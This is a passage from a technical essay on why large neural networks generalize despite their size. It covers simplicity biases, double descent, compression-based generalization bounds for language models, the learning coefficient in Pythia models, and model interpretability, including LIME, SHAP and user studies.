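3. A soft preference for simplicity leads training to a simple solution if one fits, and leaves the complicated ones available if the data require them.
4. Large neural networks have such a preference, and it tends to become stronger as they grow.
5. So large networks can predict well, provided that the patterns in real data are also fairly simple.

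Wilson illustrates the first three steps with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. Training minimizes the misfit to the data plus a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient wⱼ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty multiplies the squared coefficient of x by 2 and that of x¹⁵ by 32,768.

Suppose the only data point is y = 6 at x = 1, and the model has just two terms, x and x². A perfect fit needs coefficients that add up to 6. Equal penalties make them 3 and 3, while γ = 2 makes them 4 and 2. If the second term is x¹⁰ instead, its coefficient falls to about 0.01. The model can still give a high power a large coefficient, but only if the data strongly support it.

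Wilson compared a quadratic, an ordinary polynomial of order 15 and a polynomial of order 15 with the increasing penalty. He fitted them to three problems of different complexity, with training sets of various sizes, and averaged the results over 100 fits. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case. In another experiment, a penalized polynomial of order 150 gave reasonable fits to both simple and complicated curves, and could also pass through every point of pure noise. Zhang's networks seemed so puzzling because they too could memorize noise and still fit real patterns well.

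These demonstrations are small, and the penalty suits the problems. It would make predictions worse if the true curve consisted mainly of high powers. Still, the demonstrations show that a model can have a huge hypothesis class without overfitting. Wilson adds that some long-established guarantees depend on how strongly the preference favours the chosen solution, or on how compressible that solution is, rather than on the size of the hypothesis class.

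Structural risk minimization, which Sterkenburg defends, is one way to express a soft preference. Wilson complains that analysts usually treat it as a way to arrive at a model of moderate size. He objects similarly to Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, which reports that the average likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson says this happens only because Bishop's prior lets every coefficient vary equally. If the prior became narrower for higher powers, the average likelihood could favour a polynomial of any order, however high. Chicago Booth's *Why AI Models Work When Theory Suggests They Shouldn’t* reports that Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov take much the same view. Their priors are loose for basic terms and tight for complex ones, and whether double descent appears depends on that choice.

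### Do neural networks have this preference?

Nobody adds an increasing penalty of this kind to a neural network, so the fourth step needs separate evidence. Wilson's explanation relies on "flat" settings of the weights, where small changes hardly affect the training error. Flat solutions tend to be simple, and they take up a larger share of all possible settings as a network grows, so training is more likely to end in one. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. These networks predicted about as well as normally trained ones, which suggests that the preference for simple solutions does not come only from gradient descent. He admits that it is still an open question why this preference should strengthen with size.

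Researchers dispute some of the supporting measurements. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) explains double descent by the number of directions in weight space that the data determine, and reports that this number falls past the interpolation threshold. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression it does not fall once parameters outnumber data points, so it cannot explain double descent there.

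Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*. They trained networks on rules with seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. The training set contained the right answers for 64 combinations, and the networks had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such set, and a learner that picks one of them at random predicts no better than chance.

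Mingard and colleagues then weakened the networks' bias toward simple rules by giving the initial weights a wider spread. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but the one with the weaker bias made many more errors on new data when the true rule was simple. When the true rule was very complex, both did badly. The experiment is tiny by modern AI standards, but it changes the bias while holding the parameter count fixed, which comparisons between small and large networks cannot do. It supports Wilson's second and third steps and the condition in the fifth.

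### What may still need a new theory

Wilson regards representation learning as the most distinctive property of deep learning. A polynomial or random-feature regression combines features that are fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features from the data. For instance, two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle learns to represent them similarly. It can then recognize a 60-degree turn after training only on quite different angles.

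He mentions two other properties. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, and one trained only to continue text can forecast series of numbers about as well as models built for forecasting. Separately trained networks are often connected by a path of weight settings along which training error stays close to zero, even though networks along the path make different predictions. He notes that other models can share these properties to some extent.

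Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, put much more weight on the gaps in existing theory. They argue that neural networks learn and predict better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, and they call for a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics. It would predict from first principles how training proceeds, what a network learns to represent and how well it performs.

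Part of Lavie and colleagues' case concerns linearized networks, approximations that keep only the linear effect of each weight. The mathematics of these networks is well understood, reproduces double descent and accurately predicts their test error. But their internal features hardly change during training, and the theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. A simple model can therefore show double descent and still lack the ability to learn features that makes neural networks useful. Lavie and colleagues also suggest that the new phenomena may call for new theories, and observe that networks often predict well even when the conditions in existing proofs do not hold.

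A more philosophical objection is that a preference for simplicity explains little by itself. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines an idealized method of prediction that favours short computer programs, argues that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so even bad predictors favour simplicity in some sense. An explanation therefore has to specify the kind of simplicity and give a reason to expect it in the data. Mingard and colleagues specify the kind, measuring a rule's complexity by how far a standard compression method can shorten its table of answers. It is harder to explain why images and language should be simple in the same sense, and Wilson's small polynomials cannot settle that question.

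Wilson seems to be right that double descent and benign overfitting don't show that the principles of prediction have changed. Both occur in models that statisticians understand well. But his argument mostly explains why a network that has found a simple solution will predict well. Simon and colleagues want to know in advance which solution a network will find and how much data it will need. Existing theory is much less useful for answering those questions.

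### What happens to the argument for fewer parameters

When a model has far fewer parameters than data, it looks more accurate on its training data than it is on new cases, by an amount that grows with the number of adjustable parameters. Akaike and Schwarz devised AIC and BIC for this setting. Forster and Sober's argument for simplicity includes this relationship as a premise, but it is false as a general claim. Past the interpolation threshold, training error stays at zero as parameters are added, while the error on new cases can fall.

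A model's fit to its training data overstates its accuracy on new data to the extent that the model responds to noise in the training data. The number of parameters is a good guide to this response only when nothing constrains the coefficients. If a penalty or the fitting algorithm favors small coefficients, the effective number of parameters is a better guide.

Sterkenburg's argument needs a similar change. An analyst who wants a guarantee based on the VC dimension must keep the hypothesis class simple, but Wilson points to guarantees that allow a class of any size, as long as the analyst commits to a preference among the hypotheses before seeing the data. Knowledge of the subject is still just as important, because a poorly chosen preference can lead to bad predictions, as a poorly chosen small class can.

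These results therefore still support a form of parsimony by constraints, with a preference instead of a strict limit, but not parsimony by components. In the regression with one data point, the solution (0, 2.5) fits perfectly with a single variable, but the solver returns (1, 2), which uses both. In a model with billions of weights, the same tendency can spread one effect across many of them. A large model can therefore be simple enough to predict well without having a short list of parts that a person could read.

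## Measuring how complex a large language model really is

### Parameters and tokens

Unlike the largest models in the double descent experiments, most language models have fewer parameters than training examples, if each token counts as an example. A developer with a fixed computing budget can use it for a larger network or for more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*. Many developers train a smaller network on far more text than that (about 4,500 tokens per parameter for Qwen 3 8B), because a smaller network costs less to run after training.

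Both the parameter count and the token count are open to question. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters to process each token. Neighbouring tokens depend on one another, so a cautious statistician might count documents instead. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Whether a language model has more parameters than data depends on what the analyst treats as one observation, and this choice also affects what anyone can guarantee about the model's error.

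### Compression bounds

The guarantee that Sterkenburg relies on depends on the flexibility of the whole hypothesis class, which for a large network is enormous. A compression bound depends instead on how few bits can describe the one model that training produced. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + Δ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

where C is the size of the compressed model in bits, m is the number of independent training examples, and Δ is the range of possible errors on one example.

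The proof starts with a model fixed before the analyst sees the data. Its training error is an average of m independent numbers, and the chance that this average falls below the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²/Δ²). But a trained model is chosen using the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. The analyst therefore fixes a code for describing models in advance and divides the allowed failure probability δ among the candidates, giving a model with a C-bit description a share of δ/2^C. Setting e^(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the second term of the bound.

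Such a code is a soft inductive bias towards models with short descriptions. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single model to a probability distribution over models. The penalty then depends on how much the distribution after training differs from one the analyst chose beforehand.

Suppose the error is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is wrong, so that Δ is 1, and the training data contain 10¹² tokens. If we ignore the dependence between tokens and the tiny contribution of δ, a model with a billion 16-bit weights has a second term of

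√(1.6 × 10¹⁰ × 0.69 / (2 × 10¹²)) ≈ 0.07

Compressing the same model to 10⁹ bits reduces the term to about 0.02. With a training error of 45%, the true error would be at most 52% in the first case and 47% in the second. In practice, heavy compression also raises the training error, and the bound applies to the compressed model, so the best guarantee comes from balancing smaller size against higher training error.

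However, this term depends heavily on how dependent the tokens are. If the 10¹² tokens come from 10⁹ documents and only the documents are independent, the term for the uncompressed model is 2.4, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. Even if the model is compressed to 10⁹ bits, the term is about 0.6.

### Guarantees for real language models

A generalization bound is vacuous if it is no better than the error of random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. It counted each document as one sample, so the networks had to be extremely compressed. They began with random weights that anyone could regenerate from a short seed. Training then adjusted a small set of numbers, and a fixed formula used these to compute the changes to all the other weights. The method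 gave non-vacuous bounds for networks with more than 800 million parameters, but the compressed networks wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens as data points. They compared the model's loss on each actual token with its expected loss over all the tokens that might have followed the same text. These differences average out over a long sequence even though the tokens depend on one another. With so many more data points, ordinary compression was enough, and they could use versions of Meta's Llama 2 models whose weights other researchers had rounded to about 2 bits each. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the top guess of the 7-billion-parameter model is guaranteed to be wrong at most 47.5% of the time, and that of the 70-billion-parameter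 model at most 58.3%.

The larger model has the weaker guarantee because its description is ten times as long. By the formula above, 2 bits per weight add about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one. The gap between these two additions is larger than the difference between the two bounds, so the larger model must have fitted the data slightly better.

These bounds limit how badly the model would do if the passages in the data had continued differently, but not how badly it would do on new passages. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so a model cannot do well by memorizing the one in the data. They also trained GPT-2 networks on two kinds of number sequence, one generated by short formulas and the other random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the networks lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much sooner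 than the formula-generated ones. Memorized facts therefore seem to take up more of a model's description than general patterns do.

Finzi and colleagues derived a tighter bound using the model's usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The main quantity in the bound is the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. For a model compressed to 3 bits per parameter and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this is about 0.1 nats per token.

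In the example, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats. The largest part of this limit, about 1.2 nats, is the model's compressed size per token multiplied by the loss from random guessing, which is 11 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000. Another 0.5 nats come from mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, which limits the loss on any single token. Most of the rest comes from rounding the weights. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the true loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats. That is far below the 11 nats from random guessing, but it is still a very loose limit, because the real gap between the loss on training text and on new text is tiny when a model sees each passage only once or a few times.

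Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the weights from many stages of training. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the bound improved with model size. The larger models were less sensitive to rounding, and their losses varied less from token to token. The bound's two largest terms did not shrink, because both depend on the number of bits per token, which they held fixed.

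They therefore estimated the information in a model without counting weights. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, both train their networks on it, and they repeat this for each remaining token in the dataset. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length that the trained network would need to encode the same data gives an upper limit on the information in the network itself.

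For the Pythia models, this limit grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model with twice as many parameters and twice as much data would contain only about 40% more information, so its description would be shorter relative to the data. At Pythia's sizes, counting 4 bits per weight gives a lower and therefore better limit. If the trend continues, the new method should give the lower limit for models larger than around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

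Finzi and colleagues say this argument shows that the information in a model is limited, but not why. The argument depends on the shape of the training curve, which they take as given. They also have no explanation for the pattern of curvature that makes large networks easy to round. Their bound applies to one token at a time, so it does not directly limit the errors in a whole passage or measure the quality of what a model writes.

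### Weights that the data do not pin down

BIC's penalty for k parameters is (k/2) ln n because the range of plausible values for each parameter that the data determine shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In a neural network, many weights can change together without affecting the predictions. In some networks, for example, the predictions stay the same if the weights leading into a unit are doubled and those leading out of it are halved. No amount of data can identify such weights individually, so their ranges do not shrink and BIC penalizes them too heavily.

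The smallest example has two weights, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Any pair that adds up to zero fits perfectly. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the pairs with a loss below a tolerance of 0.01 form a diagonal strip that covers about 10% of the square. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the strip covers about 1%. Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 reduces the area by a factor of 10, so the area is proportional to the tolerance raised to the power ½. If the loss were u² + v² instead, the pairs within the tolerance would form a disc whose area would shrink by a factor of 100, so the power would be 1.

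This power is the local learning coefficient, λ. More precisely, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the data determine all k parameters, λ is k/2. A direction adds nothing to λ if the loss does not change along it, and ¼ instead of ½ if the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed.

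The corrected penalty is λ ln n. With 10,000 observations, BIC's penalty for the two weights is 9.2, but the correct penalty is 4.6 because the data determine only the sum of the weights. The same formula also gives a description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a sender can transmit a good enough version of the model in about λ ln n nats, plus smaller terms. They assume that the network can represent the true process exactly and that observations are independent, though they acknowledge that text violates the independence assumption.

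Different solutions of the same network can have different values of λ, so the trade-off between fit and complexity that BIC describes for different models can also occur within one model. A solution with loss L per example has a total score of about nL + λ ln n on n examples, where lower is better. Suppose one solution has a λ of 10, and another has a λ of 50 but a loss 0.01 nats lower per example. The simpler solution has the better score up to about 43,000 examples, after which the more complex one does. The theory of such switches is well developed for Bayesian learning, but Urdshals and colleagues describe similar observations in ordinary training as only empirical so far.

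### Estimating λ in Pythia models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A program makes many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring settings with low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average. This average is higher when the data constrain more directions. With suitable scaling, each constrained direction contributes ½, so the two-weight example gives ½.

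Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how far they could compress Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. Models with a higher estimated λ needed more values, as the theory predicts. Over a large part of training, the relationship was nearly linear for each model, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect line).

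This evidence is weaker than it appears from the R². Each line follows one model through training, and both λ and the number of values rise during training. Any two quantities that rise steadily will be closely correlated, and when Urdshals and colleagues plotted the number of values against the training step instead of λ, the curves looked similar.

They also acknowledge problems with the estimator. The conditions that would guarantee correct sampling do not all hold for neural networks. The estimates also depend on a setting called the temperature, and the only theoretically justified choice makes sampling unstable. They describe the resulting values as unrealistic because they are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters.

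A rough calculation shows that the estimates of λ are unrealistically low. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), a Pythia model is trained on about 300 billion tokens. With that n and a λ of 500, λ ln n is about 2.4 kilobytes, roughly a page of text, which cannot hold everything a language model has learned about words, grammar and facts. BIC's formula gives too high a figure, about 19 bits per weight, or 16 gigabytes for the largest model that Urdshals and colleagues tested. Finzi and colleagues rounded the same model to 4 bits per weight, or about 3.5 gigabytes, and the loss rose by only a fraction of a nat. The estimates of λ may still be useful for comparing stages in the training of one model, but not as an absolute measure of its complexity.

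### The bracket circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the parts of a network that the data constrain most are also the parts that perform the task. They divided Pythia-1B into 144 components and studied how it completes strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", at 154 stages of training. When a closing bracket comes next, the fully trained model ranks the correct one first about 60% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point.

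Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit, a set of components that carry out the computation together, without using any measure of curvature. It has 26 components in five stages. The first stage encodes each bracket, and the second keeps track of which brackets are still open. Later stages look up the type of bracket needed, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. When they removed the information about open brackets from the second stage, accuracy on new strings fell from 61% to 15%. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information barely changed accuracy.

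They then measured the causal effect and total Fisher information of all 144 components at each stage of training. A component's causal effect is how much the model's predictions changed when they set its output to zero. Its total Fisher information measures how sharply the predictions change as its weights move. The two tended to change together, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

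Much of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher information with the median causal effect of all the components, instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. They also calculated the 0.51 using total curvature rather than λ. In the fully trained model, the estimate of λ for each component had a rank correlation of 0.64 with its causal effect on the bracket task. On ordinary text containing brackets, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

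Counting the directions that the data constrain gave a different result. Changes in this count correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 among the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 inside it. The circuit's components became more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrained. The analyst also has to decide how flat a direction must be to be excluded from the count, because the curvatures range continuously from steep to nearly flat. Even a perfect measurement would therefore not give a single effective number of parameters.

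Their warnings about the usual sampler are more serious than those of Urdshals and colleagues. The sampler is supposed to stay close to the trained weights, but with their first settings it moved the weights by nearly five times their typical size. In the fully trained model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 nats to 10.6, about as bad as random guessing. Standard settings moved the weights by three times their typical size and gave negative estimates of λ in at least 21 of 24 tests, although λ cannot be negative. When they restrained the sampler enough to preserve the model's predictions, the samples reflected only the restraint. They therefore limited their main measurements to changes that leave the predictions almost intact. Urdshals and colleagues used different settings, so these tests do not prove their estimates wrong, but they are a good reason to check how far the sampler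 moved the weights.

### Is a large language model parsimonious?

As a family of possible models, a large network is not parsimonious by constraints, because it can fit almost any pattern, including pure noise. But a trained language model can be about as compact, in proportion to its data, as a small regression. In the example from Finzi and colleagues, describing the weights takes 0.15 bits per training token and encoding the text with the model's help takes about 2.9, so the model's description is about 5% as long as the encoded data. For the hospital's logistic regression with three coefficients, the model took 12 bits and the data took 173, a ratio of about 7%.

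This comparison depends on counting tokens as the data and on rounding the weights to 3 bits. Training a network of the same size on less text gives a less favourable ratio. The measured bounds apply only to predicting the next token in familiar contexts, but they are good evidence that the number of weights, or of bits used to store them, greatly exaggerates the complexity of a trained language model.

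None of this makes a language model parsimonious by components. Rounding the weights shortens the description but leaves every weight in place. Even a simple skill like closing brackets involves 26 components, which average several million weights each and also help the model process ordinary text. A low λ would mean that many weights are redundant, but it would not identify the combinations that matter. In the two-weight example, the formula shows that only the sum u + v affects the loss. Nobody has such a formula for a network with a billion weights, and finding out which combinations matter and what they stand for is a separate problem.

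## What makes a model interpretable

People cannot always understand a short description, and a model they do understand may still be wrong about the world. Dubova and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of interpretability. A model has intrinsic interpretability if people can understand what it does, and external interpretability if its parts reveal something true about the world. The regression is intrinsically interpretable to a doctor who can turn the smoking coefficient of 0.7 into an odds ratio of 2.0 and use it to work out a patient's risk. It also has external interpretability if smoking really does double the odds of infection.

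### Lipton's distinctions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word. He described several kinds of transparency that they might have in mind:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
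- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the fitting procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

The hospital's logistic regression has all of these. A prediction takes a few minutes with a calculator, each coefficient is a difference in log-odds, and the likelihood normally has a single peak that standard software will find. A large language model has almost none of them. Its inputs are readable words, but its individual weights have no known meaning, and nobody can prove in advance what training will produce. Computing a single token by hand, at one multiplication or addition per second, would take most of a century even for the small model with 1.48 billion parameters.

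Lipton argued that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of variables can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model may also need elaborate constructed variables to match a neural network's accuracy, and those variables are harder to explain than the raw data.

Later authors use "algorithmic transparency" differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that produces an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires only that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. Taken literally, this definition would include any neural network with published weights. Lipton's advice to choose a definition before claiming that a model is interpretable is still sound.

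### Is a small model easier to read?

Having fewer components often makes a model easier to understand. Dubova and colleagues mention small decision trees that have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. But they also give cases in which a model's size is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand.

A formula by Steven Piantadosi can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant when its single parameter is changed. A simpler formula shows how this is possible. Let f(x) be the fractional part of 100ˣθ. If θ is 0.20355065, then f(x) is about 0.20, 0.36, 0.51 and 0.65 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is nearly a straight line. If θ is 0.20802080, the values are about 0.21, 0.80, 0.21 and 0.80, which form a zigzag. The parameter stores the heights of the curve as pairs of digits, so a long enough θ can store any shape.

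Anyone with a calculator can run this formula, but the size of θ means nothing. The two values of θ differ by less than 0.005 but give completely different curves. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the kinds of transparency as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. The formula is a counterexample, at least if simulating a model just means carrying out its calculations.

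A model with many parts can still be interpretable if only a few of them act at once. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions about each patient can contain 1,023 questions in total. Nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, but a doctor can check any one prediction by reading ten questions. Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction. Dubova and colleagues argue that a sparse model of this kind can be easier to interpret than a smaller one in which every parameter responds to many inputs. Researchers rely on the same idea when they search for readable features inside large models.

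Interpretability also depends on the reader. Dubova and colleagues describe a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons. The model is hard to follow neuron by neuron, but it makes sense to someone who knows which brain areas the neurons belong to.

Even experts can misread a very small model. According to Dubova and colleagues, Soyer and Hogarth found in 2012 that academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression with one variable and did not notice that they had misunderstood it. Suppose a regression table shows that a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average, with a standard error of 0.2, in a trial of 10,000 patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 10. The coefficient is ten standard errors from zero, which looks decisive, but a randomly chosen treated patient would have a lower reading than a randomly chosen untreated one only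 about 56% of the time.

### The price of LEGO sets

People can understand a regression perfectly and still draw false conclusions from it about the world. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with *What Determines the Price of LEGO Sets?*, published on Bayesian Spectacles. In it, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and four co-authors used data on 265 sets to examine how price is related to the minimum age printed on the box.

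Sets for older children cost more overall, with a strong positive correlation between age and price. Among sets with the same number of pieces, they cost less, and the correlation is −0.31. Holding weight constant as well gives a correlation of 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero in these data. A Bayesian comparison favoured no association by about 4.5 to one.

The sign can change because sets for older children tend to have more pieces. Suppose that price depends on age with coefficient b₁ and on the number of pieces with coefficient b₂, and that the number of pieces rises by d for each year of age. A regression on age alone then gives a coefficient of

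b₁ + b₂d

If each piece adds $0.10, each year of age subtracts $1 at a given number of pieces, and each year brings 50 more pieces, the price rises by −1 + 0.10 × 50, or $4, per year of age when the number of pieces also changes. Both coefficients are correct. A parent budgeting for future birthdays needs the +$4, while someone choosing between two 500-piece sets needs the −$1. Neither necessarily shows how the price would change if the company printed a different age on the same box.

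The scale of measurement can also change the sign of a correlation, even in an analysis with only four variables that are all easy to understand. When Wagenmakers and his co-authors took logarithms of price and number of pieces, the correlation at a given number of pieces was close to zero. It became −0.27 when they also held weight constant, and +0.23 when they used the logarithm of weight instead.

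### What the fit does not check

A coefficient describes a cause only if the equation has roughly the right form, includes the variables that need to be held constant, and omits those that should not be. How well the model fits cannot confirm all of this, because the likelihood depends only on the recorded data. An unrecorded difference between smokers and non-smokers could produce the same data, and so the same likelihood, as a real effect of smoking.

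Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, which may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Dubova and colleagues conclude that a model often has to become more complex to represent the world faithfully. This is true of the vaccine example, but adding a variable can also distort a coefficient. Infections lengthen hospital stays, so adding length of stay to the hospital's regression would improve its fit. The smoking coefficient would then compare smokers and non-smokers who stayed equally long, which would probably hide part of the effect of smoking.

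A coefficient can also be dangerous to act on even when it describes the data accurately. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept their risk low.

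Intrinsic interpretability is useful here because a doctor who can read the model can see that something is wrong. Deciding what to do about it requires knowing how the hospital treats its patients, which is not in the equation. Rohrer et al. (2022) similarly argue that when psychologists model how one variable affects another through a third, a single statistical analysis can rarely settle the question.

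### Do people make better use of transparent models?

Because people can feel that they understand a model when they do not, researchers have to test what they can do with it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by how often people correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also tested whether understanding a model leads to better decisions. They ran four pre-registered experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression:

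price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants used this two-variable model and others used one with eight variables. Within each group, some could see the coefficients and others saw only a black box. With one exception, the apartments and the rounded predictions were the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

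The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-variable model's coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box followed theirs, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

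The last apartment was invented, with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, of which $700,000 was for the second and third bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The test statistics imply that this effect was small, roughly 0.2 standard deviations, while the advantage in guessing the model's predictions was roughly 0.9.

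A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national median, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer put them at a disadvantage. The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model's errors, but the difference was not significant when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

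This is good evidence that transparency does not automatically help people catch errors, but it comes from laypeople using one kind of model for one task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they themselves used the model's coefficients to find its weakness. They saw that it put a very high value on extra bathrooms, so they designed an apartment to exploit this. Transparency may be more useful to an analyst looking for faults than to someone working through a list of cases.

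### LIME and SHAP

Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc interpretability, which means extracting useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. He thinks humans are interpretable only in the second sense, since people may explain a decision through a different process from the one they used to make it.

LIME, which Ribeiro and others introduced in 2016, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the original model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. For a model whose output is x², LIME would find a slope of about 6 near x = 3 and about −6 near x = −3. Each slope is accurate near its own point but doesn't give the model's full formula.

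SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the inputs. It uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. As Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, set it out, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. This amounts to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when i joins.

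Suppose that a model gives these risks of infection:

| | No diabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 10% | 30% |
| Smoker | 20% | 50% |

We want to explain why the 50% for a smoker with diabetes is 40 points higher than the figure for a patient with neither risk factor. If we add smoking first, it adds 10 points and diabetes then adds 30. If we add diabetes first, it adds 20 points and smoking then adds 20. Averaged over the two orders, smoking adds 15 points and diabetes adds 25, which sum to the 40-point difference.

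These numbers describe the model's output, not its mechanism. They would be the same for a table with four entries, an equation or a neural network that gave the same four risks. They also don't show that smoking and diabetes together add more than the sum of their separate effects. The table gives this patient a risk of 30% as a non-smoker, but a doctor might infer 35% from the SHAP values. Like a regression coefficient, a SHAP value does not establish that smoking causes infections.

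The result also depends on what replaces an absent input. If the patient is compared with the average over equal numbers of the four types of patient, smoking contributes 8.75 points instead of 15. Some variants account for correlations in the data, which can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only diabetes, predicting a risk of 10% without it and 50% with it. Suppose also that half of patients smoke, and these are exactly the patients with diabetes. Ignoring this correlation when replacing absent values gives smoking 0 points and diabetes 20. Accounting for it gives them 10 each, because every patient who smokes also has diabetes.

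With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets, so KernelSHAP, a common version, samples some of them and estimates the contributions by weighted regression. The same approach can estimate how much each word in a prompt changes a language model's output, but the analyst must choose what replaces a missing word. The result would not identify which circuits inside the network produced the answer.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether SHAP explanations help people make decisions. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with one of eight variants of SHAP or with no explanation. The 3,735 reviews covered five datasets, and the screen layout stayed the same.

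None of the explanation variants reliably improved participants' accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Three of the variants raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about 50 to 60%. An explanation that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could lead them to rely too much on the model. Explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs did not seem clearer to participants and were associated with lower confidence.

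Cynthia Rudin has argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box ones. How much they would lose by doing so depends on whether interpretable models predict less well.

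## Whether interpretable models predict worse

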